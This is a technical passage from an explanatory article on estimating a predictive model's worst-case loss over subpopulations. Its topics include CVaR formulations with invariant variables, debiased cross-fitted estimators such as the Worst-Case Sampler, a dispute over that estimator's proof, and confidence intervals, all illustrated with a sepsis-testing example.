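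where $q_{1-t}(\mu)$ is the (1−t)-quantile of μ. In words, line up the patients from the highest conditional loss to the lowest and average over the first fraction α of the line.

Suppose the evaluator lets disease status and test ordering both shift, still at α = 0.5. The line starts with the sick untested patients (8% of everyone), followed by the healthy tested ones (8%) and the sick tested ones (12%). Healthy untested patients supply the remaining 22%. The worst-case loss is

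$$\frac{0.08(0.70)+0.08(0.40)+0.12(0.20)+0.22(0.05)}{0.5}=0.246.$$

The quantile form, with a single threshold of 0.05, also gives 2(0.08 × 0.65 + 0.08 × 0.35 + 0.12 × 0.15) + 0.05 = 0.246.

The subgroup now includes every sick patient, so disease prevalence doubles from 20% to 40%. Clinicians at this worst-case hospital still test 60% of the sick, but they test about 27% of the healthy, up from 10%. An evaluator interested in ordering habits would get a larger number here, but much of it would reflect a sicker population.

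The example also shows how ties can cause errors. A common shortcut is to average the loss over everyone at or above the quantile. Li and colleagues state that this works if no positive share of patients has a conditional loss exactly at the quantile. Here the quantile is 0.05, and 72% of patients have exactly that loss. Everyone else has a higher loss, so the shortcut averages over all patients and gives the ordinary mean of 0.148, which is wrong. Averaging only over patients strictly above 0.05 gives 0.40, which is also wrong. The quantile form gives the correct value, 0.246, without any adjustment.

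Subbaswamy and colleagues illustrate the effect of an invariant variable with two continuous features. They draw $X_1$ and $X_2$ independently from a standard normal distribution and set the outcome to 1 if $X_1$ exceeds $\sin(2X_2)$. The true boundary is wavy, so a linear classifier makes errors near it. They look for the worst 10% of points under cross-entropy loss. If both features may shift, this subgroup consists of the misclassified points furthest from the classifier's boundary. If only $X_2$ may shift given $X_1$, the subgroup must contain a tenth of the points at each value of $X_1$. It therefore has to include a tenth of the points with $X_1$ above 1, which should be fairly easy to classify because the sine never exceeds 1 and their outcome is always 1.

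### What happens when a variable changes groups

An evaluator may be unsure whether a variable such as disease status belongs in $Z$, $W$ or $V$. This choice can affect the result, and two rules describe how.

Moving a variable from $W$ to $Z$ never raises the worst-case loss. Call the variable $A$. The conditional loss doesn't change, because it depends on $W$ and $Z$ together and $A$ was already among them. Only the quotas become stricter. A selection rule must now take a fraction α from every group that $Z$ and $A$ define jointly. Any rule that does so also takes α from each of the larger groups that $Z$ alone defines, since

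$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid Z]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[h\mid Z,A]\mid Z\big]=\alpha.$$

Every rule allowed after the move was therefore allowed before it, so the maximum over the allowed rules can't increase. The quantile form leads to the same conclusion because the threshold may now also depend on $A$, and a minimum over more functions can't be higher.

Moving a variable from $V$ to $W$ never lowers the worst-case loss. This time the quotas stay the same, but the conditional loss becomes more detailed. Let $\mu'(W,A,Z)$ be the new conditional loss. The old one is its average over $A$, so $\mu=\mathbb{E}[\mu'\mid W,Z]$. Any old rule is still available, because a rule may ignore $A$, and it selects the same total loss as before:

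$$\mathbb{E}[h(W,Z)\,\mu'(W,A,Z)]=\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mathbb{E}[\mu'\mid W,Z]\big]=\mathbb{E}[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)].$$

The new search can thus always match the old result, and it may find something worse.

In the example, test ordering always belongs to $W$, and the evaluator can put disease status in any of the three groups.

| Share α | Disease in V | Disease in Z | Disease in W |
|---|---|---|---|
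| 1 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| 0.5 | 0.181 | 0.216 | 0.246 |
| 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.480 |
| 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.460 | 0.640 |

As the rules require, no number in the last column is lower than the others in its row. No such rule applies to moving a variable from $V$ to $Z$. In this table, the move raises the worst-case loss, because the search can now separate the sick untested patients, on whom the model does worst, from the healthy untested ones. But the move can also lower it. Suppose clinicians tested all of the sick patients and none of the healthy, with losses of 0.20 for the sick and 0.05 for the healthy. The worst case at α = 0.5 would be 0.11 with disease in $V$, but only the mean loss of 0.08 with disease in $Z$, because nothing could then shift.

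The cautious choice is therefore to put a doubtful variable in $W$. If the evaluator puts disease status there, the result is also an upper bound on the values for the other two choices. This bound is pessimistic, and can be considerably so when the subgroup share is small. Li and colleagues describe a similar scale for their attributes, from a single variable to the most conservative choice of all the features and the outcome.

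### Why the loss is averaged before the selection

Selecting the patients with the highest observed losses, instead of using the conditional loss, would change the kind of shift under study.

Suppose the losses in the example are error rates, so each patient's loss is 0 or 1 and the model is wrong on 14.8% of patients. At α = 0.5, a subgroup chosen by individual loss would contain every patient the model got wrong, and the rest would be patients it got right. Its error rate would be 0.148/0.5 = 29.6%, which is higher than both 21.6% and 24.6%.

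The difference arises because outcomes changed within each kind of patient. The model is wrong on 20% of the sick tested patients. If the search fills the rest of the subgroup evenly from the correct predictions, that error rate rises to about 38%. But the evaluator assumed that the distribution of everything else given $W$ and $Z$ stays the same, which implies that the error rate stays at 20%. Selecting on raw losses is the same as moving all the remaining variables into $W$, so by the second rule it can never give a lower number.

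When the loss is 0 or 1 and there are no invariant variables, the result depends only on the overall error rate, as with the 80%-accurate classifier. Two models with the same error rate therefore get the same result, even if one model's errors are all in one recognizable group of patients and the other's are scattered at random.

Duchi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a regression line through the origin. In their simulated data, 85% of the points have positive values of $x$ and 15% have negative values. The outcome is $|x|$, plus normally distributed noise on the positive side only. Ordinary training produces a line with a slope of about 1. Its average absolute error is 1 on the negative side, where the line slopes the wrong way, and about 0.80 on the positive side, where the error comes entirely from noise.

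For this line, the CVaR of the raw losses at α = 0.15 is about 1.9, and about three quarters of the selected points are noisy ones from the positive side. With the conditional loss given $x$, the worst case is about 1.16, and the search first selects the points on the negative side where the line fits worst. Duchi and colleagues trained models on both criteria, and only training on the conditional loss produced a line that fitted both sides.

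They state that the raw-loss version is strictly larger unless the features determine the outcome. But the two versions are also equal at α = 1, where both are the mean loss, and when all the individual losses for each kind of patient lie on the same side of the threshold. For any η, the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+$ within one kind of patient is at least $(\mu-\eta)_+$, by Jensen's inequality, and it is larger if some of the losses lie above η and some below.

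Averaging also removes real differences, such as the one between mild and severe cases if severity is in neither $W$ nor $Z$. Which differences count as noise therefore depends on the variables the evaluator has chosen.

### The same limit as a cap on density

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains models against a worst case, usually starts from a shift set rather than from a subgroup. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that the two descriptions coincide. They measure the distance between distributions by

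$$D_\infty(Q\,\|\,P)=\log\ \sup_A \frac{Q(A)}{P(A)},$$

where $A$ ranges over all events. A distance of at most $\log(1/\alpha)$ means that no event becomes more than 1/α times as probable. This is the same as saying that the density ratio $q/p$ is at most 1/α almost everywhere. If the ratio obeys the cap, adding it up over any event gives a probability that obeys it too. If the ratio exceeded the cap on some set of positive probability, that set would itself be an event that broke the limit.

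With invariant variables, the cap applies within each group. Define

$$h(W,Z)=\alpha\,\frac{q(W\mid Z)}{p(W\mid Z)}.$$

The earlier match between subgroups and capped weights then holds within each group, where $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and averages α, as the expectation form requires. Because $P(Z)$ doesn't change, the cap on the conditional ratio also caps the ratio of the full distributions.

Duchi et al. and Li et al. consider subgroups that make up at least a fraction α of the population, rather than exactly α. The worst-case loss is the same either way. For example, a subgroup with share 0.7 has density ratios of at most 1/0.7, which is below 1/0.5, so the set for α = 0.5 already contains it. For the same reason, the worst-case loss cannot fall as α gets smaller.

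The cap treats a shift and its reverse differently. If the testing rate among healthy patients rises from 10% to 25%, the largest density ratio is 2.5, so a search covers the change only if α is 0.4 or lower. If the rate falls from 25% to 10%, the untested share rises from 75% to 90%. The largest ratio is then only 1.2, and a search covers the change at any α up to about 0.83. So when two hospitals each have a test set for the same model, one hospital's bound may cover the other's patients but not vice versa.

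### Averaging over subgroup sizes

It may be hard to justify a single value of α. Li and colleagues propose a more general measure that averages the worst-case loss over many subgroup shares, using a probability distribution λ to say how much each share counts:

$$\int_{(0,1]} R_\alpha\, d\lambda(\alpha).$$

If the evaluator can't settle on one λ either, the measure takes the highest of these averages over a set of λs. In this part of the work, $R_\alpha$ is the version without invariant variables.

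Such an average is also a worst case over reweightings. For the four kinds of patient with disease free to shift, giving the mean loss a weight of 0.625 and the worst case at α = 0.2 a weight of 0.375 yields 0.625 × 0.148 + 0.375 × 0.480 = 0.2725. An evaluator gets the same number by weighting the worst 20% of patients by 2.5 and everyone else by 0.625. Unlike a plain subgroup, this worst case gives every kind of patient a positive weight. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* covers the general family, in which every weight lies between a floor and a ceiling. CVaR is the special case with a floor of zero.

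Li and colleagues connect their measure to coherent risk measures, which come from finance. A risk measure turns a whole distribution of losses into one number, and it is coherent if it satisfies four axioms. For a predictive model, they amount to the following:

- Convexity: if a hospital picks one of two models at random for each patient, the risk is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of the two models' risks.
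- Monotonicity: if one model has at least as high a conditional loss as another for every kind of patient, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation equivariance: adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.

A quantile on its own fails the first axiom. Suppose each of two models has a loss of 1 on 10% of patients and 0 on the rest, and they fail on different patients. The 0.85-quantile is 0 for both. If the hospital picks between them by a coin toss, 20% of patients have an expected loss of 0.5, and the quantile rises to 0.5. The CVaR at α = 0.15 falls from 0.67 for each model to 0.5 for the mixture.

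The axioms can also be used to bound the effect of an unrecorded variable. Duchi and colleagues consider a variable, such as income when predicting re-offending, that changes the conditional loss by at most δ. Monotonicity and translation equivariance imply that letting this variable shift along with the recorded ones raises the worst-case loss by at most δ.

Li and colleagues state a theorem that every measure of their general kind is coherent and law-invariant. Law-invariant means that the measure depends only on the distribution of the conditional loss, not on which patients have which loss. The converse holds under some technical conditions, chiefly that the probability space can be divided as finely as one likes. They say that the result is essentially the Kusuoka representation, which is well known in the theory of risk measures, and that their proof isn't new.

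The argument for the converse starts from the fact that a coherent measure is a worst case over some set of weightings. If the measure is also law-invariant, any weighting in the set can be rearranged among the patients, and the worst arrangement puts the largest weights on the largest losses. The weights then fall from the worst-off patient to the best-off. Any such falling profile is a stack of flat blocks, each covering the worst fraction α of patients for some α. Each block contributes one worst-case loss $R_\alpha$, and the sizes of the blocks give λ. The numerical example had two blocks, one over everyone and one over the worst 20%.

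Some coherent measures allow arbitrarily small subgroups. The higher-order versions of CVaR limit a kind of average of the weights instead of the largest weight, so a few patients can have weights far above 1/α. Li and colleagues show that these measures are also worst-case averages over subgroup sizes.

Their general measure can represent only law-invariant worst cases over distribution shifts, although they describe it as flexible enough to represent any. The worst-case loss with invariant variables usually isn't law-invariant. In the example, the healthy tested patients and the sick untested patients each make up 8% of the population. If the two groups swapped their losses of 0.40 and 0.70, the overall distribution of the conditional loss would not change, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 would stay at 0.48. But with disease status fixed, the worst case would rise from 0.32 to 0.38, because the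 larger loss would belong to the healthy, who make up 80% of the patients. The version with invariant variables still satisfies all four axioms, but no average of CVaRs over subgroup sizes can reproduce it.

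## How is the worst-case loss estimated from one test set?

The formulas for the worst-case loss require the conditional loss μ, but a test set contains only a single loss for each patient. If the model misses sepsis in a 71-year-old woman who had no test, her loss is 1. Her conditional loss is the average loss over everyone with the same $W$ and $Z$, and she may be the only such person in the data. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia identify the fact that μ is not observed as the main technical difficulty, and as what separates the problem from ordinary CVaR estimation in finance, where the losses are observed.

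If $W$ and $Z$ take only a few values, the evaluator can average the losses within each kind of patient. If they include age or blood pressure, the evaluator has to borrow information from similar patients by regression. The function of $W$ and $Z$ that comes closest to the individual losses, in mean squared error, is their conditional mean, so the evaluator solves

$$\hat\mu=\arg\min_{m}\ \sum_i \big(\ell_i-m(W_i,Z_i)\big)^2$$

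over some class of functions $m$. In effect, the evaluator trains a second model to predict where the first one goes wrong. Any regression method will do, from linear regression to a neural network, and cross-validation can help to choose between them.

### The plug-in estimate

The obvious procedure is the plug-in estimate, which Subbaswamy and colleagues describe and then argue against. It fits $\hat\mu$, substitutes it for μ in the quantile form, finds the threshold function $\hat\eta(Z)$ that minimizes the result, and averages $(\hat\mu-\hat\eta)_+/\alpha+\hat\eta$ over the patients. This works well when $W$ and $Z$ have few values. But flexible machine-learning methods converge slowly and smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, and any error left in $\hat\mu$ carries over directly into the estimated loss.

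Suppose, for example, that there are no invariant variables, the conditional loss is spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 0.2, and the test set is so large that sampling noise doesn't matter. The worst fifth of patients have conditional losses between 0.8 and 1, so the true worst-case loss is 0.90. If $\hat\mu$ is too high by 0.05 for every patient, the threshold rises to 0.85 and the plug-in estimate is 0.95. If $\hat\mu$ were too high by 0.01 instead, the estimate would also be too high by 0.01. The plug-in error is first order, meaning it shrinks only in proportion to the error in $\hat\mu$.

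Smoothing lowers the estimate. If the regression pulls every fitted loss a fifth of the way towards the average of 0.5, so that $\hat\mu=0.1+0.8\mu$, the plug-in estimate is 0.82. Noise in the fitted losses has the opposite effect. Suppose every patient has the same conditional loss of 0.5, but the fitted losses scatter evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The search selects patients whose fitted losses are too high by chance and gives an estimate of 0.58, so the model wrongly appears to perform worse on some patients than on others.

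These errors shrink with enough data if the regression can learn μ. Li and colleagues tested the plug-in on a simulated classification task in which the labels followed one rule for 95% of points and the opposite rule for the 5% with the highest values of one attribute. They let that attribute shift, set α to 0.3 and fitted μ with gradient-boosted trees. As the sample size grew from 1,000 to 256,000, with 40 repetitions at each size, the estimates approached the true value of 0.647. But regression on one attribute is about the easiest case, and these errors are a much greater concern for a hospital with ten attributes and a few thousand patients.

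### Correcting with held-out losses

The plug-in estimate is wrong by approximately the average error of $\hat\mu$ within the worst subgroup. Errors elsewhere hardly matter, because patients far below the threshold contribute nothing to $(\hat\mu-\hat\eta)_+$. The evaluator never observes μ, but can easily estimate the average of $\mu-\hat\mu$ over a group of patients with the average residual, $\ell-\hat\mu$, because the individual losses in the group average out to μ.

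The debiased estimator adds that average to the plug-in. Let $\hat h$ be 1 for patients whose fitted loss reaches the threshold and 0 for the others. The corrected estimate is the average over patients of

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}(\hat\mu-\hat\eta)_+ +\hat\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\hat h\,(\ell-\hat\mu).$$

In the first example, $\hat\mu$ is too high by 0.05, so the selected fifth of patients has an average residual of −0.05. The factor 1/α turns the sum over these patients into the subgroup's average, and the estimate drops from 0.95 to the correct 0.90. With the smoothed losses, the selected patients have an average residual of +0.08, which raises the estimate from 0.82 to 0.90. With the noisy losses, their average residual is −0.08, which lowers the estimate from 0.58 to 0.50 and removes the spurious weak spot.

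The correction fails if the evaluator calculates the residuals on the same patients that were used to train $\hat\mu$. In an extreme case, half the losses are 0, half are 1, and the regression memorizes all of them. The fitted losses then equal the observed losses, so the plug-in estimate at α = 0.2 is 1.00. The residuals are all zero, so the correction changes nothing. The evaluator therefore needs to calculate the residuals on patients that weren't used to train $\hat\mu$.

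Cross-fitting uses the whole test set for both fitting and evaluation, whereas a single split into halves would leave only half of the data for each. The evaluator divides the data into folds, fits the auxiliary functions on all but one, evaluates on the fold left out, and repeats this for each fold. Each patient is used for evaluation once and for fitting in every other round. Subbaswamy and colleagues take this scheme from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2018) by Chernozhukov and colleagues, who showed how much bias flexible regression can introduce into many kinds of plug-in estimates.

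### The Worst-Case Sampler, line by line

Subbaswamy and colleagues call their algorithm the Worst-Case Sampler. It takes the trained model, the test data with the variables sorted into $W$, $Z$ and $V$, a subgroup share and a number of folds. In their sepsis study, they used the 0-or-1 loss and split an evaluation set of 10,000 patients into ten folds.

1. Leave out one fold. On the other folds, fit $\hat\mu$ by regressing the losses on $W$ and $Z$. In the sepsis study this was kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves and penalizes large coefficients.
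2. On those same folds, calculate $\hat\mu$ for every patient and fit $\hat\eta$ by quantile regression of these values on $Z$. The sepsis study used a flexible curve in age and let the effects of age and sex on the threshold differ between patients with and without sepsis.
3. For each patient $i$ in the fold left out, calculate $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\eta_i$, and set $\hat h_i$ to 1 if $\hat\mu_i$ exceeds $\hat\eta_i$ and to 0 otherwise.
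4. Average the corrected expression over the patients in that fold.
5. Repeat for every fold and average the results.

Suppose α is 0.2 and a held-out patient has a fitted loss of 0.92 and a threshold of 0.85. If the model was wrong about this patient, the contribution is 5 × 0.07 + 0.85 + 5 × 0.08 = 1.60. If it was right, the contribution is 5 × 0.07 + 0.85 − 5 × 0.92 = −3.40. An unselected patient contributes 0.85 whether the model was right or wrong. A single contribution can fall outside the possible range of an error rate, and only the average over many patients is meaningful.

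The algorithm returns the values $\hat h_i$ along with the estimate. They mark the patients in the worst subgroup, so the evaluator can look at how old these patients are or how many of them had the test. To draw a curve of the worst-case loss against the subgroup share, the evaluator refits only the threshold for each new α, since $\hat\mu$ doesn't depend on α. (If $W$ takes only a few values, as a yes-or-no test order does, many patients share the same fitted loss. The sepsis study therefore used a version of the algorithm that adds a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties.)

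A flexible regression tends to give more extreme values on its own training patients than on new ones, so the threshold fitted in step 2 may be too high for the fold left out. This mostly does little harm to the algorithm's results, but the two groups of researchers disagree about how much a misplaced threshold matters.

### A single threshold, set again on the evaluation fold

Li and colleagues used a plug-in estimator in their 2021 conference paper. In a later preprint, they replaced it with a debiased estimator for their setting without invariant variables, where the threshold is a single number.

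They treat the worst-case loss as a function of the data distribution and ask how it changes when the distribution changes slightly. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$R_\alpha(\hat\mu)-R_\alpha(\mu)=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h\,(\ell-\hat\mu)\big]+\text{second-order terms},$$

where $R_\alpha(\hat\mu)$ is the worst-case loss that would follow if the fitted losses were correct. Moving the first term on the right to the other side gives the same correction as before.

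The difference lies in the threshold. Li and colleagues fit $\hat\mu$ on the training folds and take the (1−α)-quantile of its values, which they use only to decide which patients enter the correction. On the evaluation fold, they minimize the quantile form over a single new threshold to get the first part of the estimate. The training quantile requires only patients' attributes, not their outcomes, so an evaluator with many unlabelled records can estimate it from those.

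The estimators compare as follows in the example with conditional losses spread between 0 and 1. The plug-in column uses the threshold fitted on the training folds.

| Fitted loss $\hat\mu$ | Correct threshold for $\hat\mu$ | Fitted threshold | Plug-in | Worst-Case Sampler | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| μ + 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
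| 0.1 + 0.8μ | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.820 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| μ | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 + 0.8μ | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.825 | 0.889 | 0.884 |

If the fitted losses are right and only the threshold is wrong, the second estimator has no error, because the residuals average zero whichever patients it selects. If the fitted losses are wrong too, it can do slightly worse than the Sampler. Neither estimator is always better, but in the rows where $\hat\mu$ is wrong, both are far closer to 0.90 than the plug-in is.

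Re-optimizing the threshold on the evaluation fold is harder with invariant variables. If $Z$ includes a continuous measurement, nearly every patient has a unique value of $Z$, so an unrestricted minimization can choose a separate threshold for each patient. The best choice is then $\eta(Z_i)=\hat\mu_i$, and the minimum is the average fitted loss, as if no shift were possible. To avoid this, the evaluator has to restrict the threshold to reasonably smooth functions of $Z$ or, as the Sampler does, learn it from other patients.

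### Is the earlier estimator debiased?

In their later preprint, Li and colleagues say that Subbaswamy and colleagues made a mistake. They argue that the Sampler treats both μ and η as fitted functions, so it would have to correct for errors in both, but its correction term corrects only for errors in μ. The work by Jeong and Namkoong that inspired both estimators has no separately fitted η. Li and colleagues add that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of an optimal value, for an expression that contains no optimization. They conclude that the central theorem is wrong and that the estimator "does not appear debiased", though they qualify this with "as far as we can tell".

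The estimator and its proof are separate matters, and anyone can check the estimator with a short calculation. When $\hat h=1$, the first term of the corrected expression is $(\hat\mu-\hat\eta)/\alpha$, and the $\hat\mu$ in it cancels against the $-\hat\mu$ in the correction. When $\hat h=0$, both terms vanish. What remains is

$$\hat\eta(Z)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu\ge\hat\eta(Z)\}\,\big(\ell-\hat\eta(Z)\big).$$

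The fitted loss is now used only to select the subgroup. If the rule selects exactly a fraction α of the patients in each group defined by $Z$, the $\hat\eta$ terms cancel too, and the estimate is the average observed loss of the selected patients.

If the rule selects too few, $\hat\eta$ fills the gap. Suppose that the fitted losses are right but the threshold is 0.85 instead of 0.80. The rule then selects 15% of patients, whose losses average 0.925, and the formula in effect adds the missing 5% at a loss of 0.85 each:

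$$\frac{0.15\times 0.925+0.05\times 0.85}{0.2}=0.90625.$$

The omitted patients have losses between 0.80 and 0.85. They make up a quarter of the subgroup, and the formula overstates their losses by 0.025 on average, so the total error is 0.00625. A threshold of 0.75 gives the same error. Halving the mistake in the threshold to 0.025 cuts the error to about 0.0016, a quarter of its previous size, because the error is second-order.

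The same holds in general. Because of cross-fitting, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\eta$ are fixed functions as far as the held-out patients are concerned, so the observed loss can be replaced by its conditional mean μ when we take expectations. With the true μ and a trial threshold $t$ in the group with $Z=z$, the expected value is

$$G_z(t)=t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-t)_+\mid Z=z\big],\qquad G_z'(t)=1-\frac{P(\mu\ge t\mid Z=z)}{\alpha}.$$

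This is the objective of the quantile form within one group, so its slope in η is zero at the true quantile (if there are no ties). A small error in η hardly changes the objective, so η needs no separate correction.

A small error in $\hat\mu$ has no first-order effect either, because it can only move patients near the threshold in or out of the subgroup, and for them $\mu-\eta$ is close to zero.

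### The error that remains

The exact remaining error also has a simple form. Write $m$ for the expected value of the estimator with the fitted functions held fixed. Adding and subtracting $(\mu-\hat\eta)_+/\alpha$ gives $m-R_\alpha=A-B$, where

$$A=\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}(\mu-\hat\eta)_+\Big]-R_\alpha,\qquad B=\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mu-\hat\eta|\;\mathbf{1}\{\text{wrongly selected or left out}\}\big].$$

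Here a patient is wrongly selected or left out if $\hat\mu$ and μ lie on opposite sides of $\hat\eta$. The term $A$ is the error from a misplaced threshold. It can't be negative, since every threshold gives an upper bound in the quantile form. The term $B$ is the error from selecting the wrong patients, and it can't be negative either.

Now assume that the density of μ within each group never exceeds some number $c$. The second derivative of $G_z$ is the density at $t$ divided by α, and its first derivative is zero at the true threshold, so $A$ is at most $c/(2\alpha)$ times the mean squared error of $\hat\eta$. For $B$, let ε be the largest error in $\hat\mu$. If μ and $\hat\mu$ lie on opposite sides of $\hat\eta$, then μ lies within ε of it. Few patients are that close, and each costs little. Integrating $|\mu-\hat\eta|$ over that narrow band gives at most $c\varepsilon^2$. Together,

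$$-\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2}{\alpha}\ \le\ m-R_\alpha\ \le\ \frac{c}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\eta-\eta)^2\big].$$

Errors appear in both bounds only as squares. In the uniform example, $c$ is 1, and a threshold error of 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.0025/0.4 = 0.00625, which equals the error found above.

So the objection to the estimator itself seems to be wrong, at least when the conditional loss has a bounded density within each group. Li and colleagues are right that η must be accounted for as well as μ, but it is enough that this threshold already minimizes the quantile form. Their own estimator relies on something similar, since the weight in its correction term contains a quantile fitted on the training folds. An error in that quantile has little effect because it is multiplied by the error in $\hat\mu$.

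*Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) supports the same conclusion with a third estimator. It studies the average effect of a treatment on the people it helps least, which is a CVaR of effects that nobody can observe directly. Its algorithm fits the quantile separately on the out-of-fold data, as the Sampler does, and the paper claims that small errors in all four fitted quantities, including the quantile, have no first-order effect on the estimate.

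### Problems in the published proof

The criticism of the proof is stronger. Danskin's theorem applies to expressions such as $\min_\eta G(\eta)$, but η is fixed in the functional in the appendix of Subbaswamy and colleagues, so citing the theorem doesn't justify the derivative. The appendix also uses α where the main text uses 1−α, and at one point it defines the path from the true μ to the fitted one with a minus sign where the later steps need a plus.

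The proof has a more serious gap in its treatment of $h$. The estimator defines $h$ by comparing $\hat\mu$ with $\hat\eta$, so $h$ jumps between 0 and 1 as these functions change. The derivative in the appendix instead treats $h$ as moving smoothly from its true value to its fitted one. This is valid if $h$ is treated as a third fitted function and all three move along straight lines, because the path still runs from the true functions to the fitted ones, but the proof doesn't explain this.

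Read in that way, the derivative at the true values reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\eta-\eta]-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[h\,(\hat\eta-\eta)]=0,$$

because the true $h$ selects a fraction α of every group that $Z$ defines. This is the same cancellation as in $G_z'$. The next part of the appendix bounds the remaining error by the share of wrongly selected patients times the largest errors in $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\eta$, which is again a product of two small quantities. The flaws therefore look repairable. The calculation here covers only the average effect of fitting errors, however. The theorem also describes how the estimate varies from one test set to another, which depends on further conditions.

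### A poor fit hides the worst subgroup

The signs in $A-B$ may matter more to an evaluator than the dispute. A misplaced threshold makes the estimate too high, while a regression that ranks patients badly makes it too low. If the threshold selects the right share of each group, $A$ and $B$ combine to leave an estimate of the true average loss in the subgroup that the regression found. That subgroup satisfies all the constraints, so its average loss can't exceed $R_\alpha$, but it may be much lower. If the fitted losses were unrelated to the real ones, the selected fifth would be a random fifth, and the estimate in the uniform example would be 0.50 instead of 0.90.

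A less extreme failure can occur in the earlier example with four kinds of patient, where the model's loss was 0.70 on sick patients without a test and 0.20 on sick patients with one. Suppose the regression misses this difference and fits a loss of 0.40 to all sick patients. The search then fills its quota of sick patients at random, and the estimated worst-case loss at α = 0.5 is 0.176 instead of 0.216. The correction can't fix this, because the residuals of a random half of the sick patients average zero.

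Both this estimator and the one by Li and colleagues remove the bias from misjudging the selected subgroup's loss, but neither can find a worse subgroup that the regression missed. An evaluator can try several regression methods and give more weight to those that find subgroups with higher held-out losses, though picking the highest of many estimates brings back some upward bias.

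## How certain is the estimate, and how small can the subgroup be?

A different sample of patients from the same hospital would give a slightly different worst-case loss. To measure this uncertainty, Subbaswamy and colleagues and Li and colleagues each offer a central limit theorem for their own estimator. Under certain conditions, the error of the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of patients:

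$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat R_\alpha-R_\alpha)\ \to\ N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the patients' contributions to the corrected average, calculated with the true μ and η. An evaluator who knew these functions would face the same uncertainty, so having to fit them costs nothing in the limit. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat R_\alpha \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

with $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation of the contributions in the test set.

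In the earlier example, conditional losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each patient's loss is either 0 or 1 and α = 0.2, an unselected patient contributes 0.80. A selected patient contributes 1.80 if the model was wrong and −3.20 if it was right. The standard deviation of these contributions is 0.70, so the interval is 0.90 ± 0.014 with 10,000 patients and 0.90 ± 0.043 with 1,000. Li and colleagues split the variance into two parts, one from differences in conditional loss between patients and one from chance in the individual losses. Here they are 0.06 and 0.43, so most of the uncertainty comes from chance.

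The interval does not account for the error that arises when the regression misidentifies the worst subgroup. The theorems' conditions are meant to make this error negligible.

### How accurate the fitted functions must be

The most demanding condition is that the largest error in $\hat\mu$ anywhere in the population must shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$. Roughly speaking, this error must fall more than tenfold when the number of patients grows a thousandfold. The error in the fitted threshold must shrink at the same rate.

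The exponent comes from the proof by Subbaswamy and colleagues, which bounds the bias using the product of the share of wrongly selected patients and the largest fitting error. Their conditions put the share below about $n^{-1/6}$ and the error below $n^{-1/3}$, so the product is smaller than $n^{-1/2}$, the size of the sampling error.

This is probably stricter than necessary. The previous section showed that if the conditional loss has a bounded density, the bias is of the order of the squared fitting error, so errors below $n^{-1/4}$ would be enough. Even that may be hard to achieve. In *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025) discuss an estimator for a similar quantity, the value of the best treatment policy. It needs the $n^{-1/4}$ rate, which they consider potentially restrictive for boosted trees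 and neural networks.

The conditional loss is much harder to estimate when there are many attributes. By a standard result in nonparametric statistics, the best possible rate for estimating a function of $d$ continuous attributes with $s$ derivatives is about $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, unless the function has further structure that makes it easier to fit, such as being additive or depending on only a few of the attributes. This rate is faster than $n^{-1/3}$ only if $s$ exceeds $d$. A twice-differentiable conditional loss meets that condition with one attribute but not with two. With ten, the rate is $n^{-1/7}$, so a thousand times as much data reduces the error by a factor of only 2.7.

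Invariant variables make estimation harder because the threshold then depends on $Z$ and must also be accurate at every value of $Z$. Without them, extra attributes worsen only the fit of μ. The causal argument for including vital signs in $Z$ therefore conflicts with the statistical argument for keeping $Z$ small.

Subbaswamy and colleagues explain that if the conditions fail because the fitted functions don't converge to the true ones, the estimate doesn't converge to the right value either. If the functions converge too slowly, the estimate may still approach the right value, but the confidence interval can be wrong.

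Some evidence suggests that the worst-case estimate can be stable even when the fitted function isn't. Jeong and Namkoong compared linear models, random forests and boosted trees on data from a survey experiment with 20,783 respondents. The experiment tested whether people are more likely to say that the government spends too much when the question mentions "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor". The fitted effects for particular kinds of respondent differed between methods by a factor of up to 25, especially at the edges of the data, but the worst-case estimates nearly agreed. This is encouraging, although three regressions can also agree because they all smooth over the same small group.

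### Ties and yes-or-no variables

The theorems also require the conditional loss to have a positive density at the threshold, so no sizeable share of patients can have a conditional loss exactly equal to it. With invariant variables, this must hold in every group that $Z$ defines.

A yes-or-no test order breaks this condition. In the example with four kinds of patient, 90% of the healthy have a conditional loss of exactly 0.05, which is also their threshold at α = 0.5. A fitted threshold of 0.06 gives a worst-case loss among the healthy of 0.128 instead of 0.120, and a fitted threshold of 0.07 gives 0.136. Doubling the error in the threshold doubles the error in the worst-case loss, so the error is first-order, and the correction term doesn't remove it.

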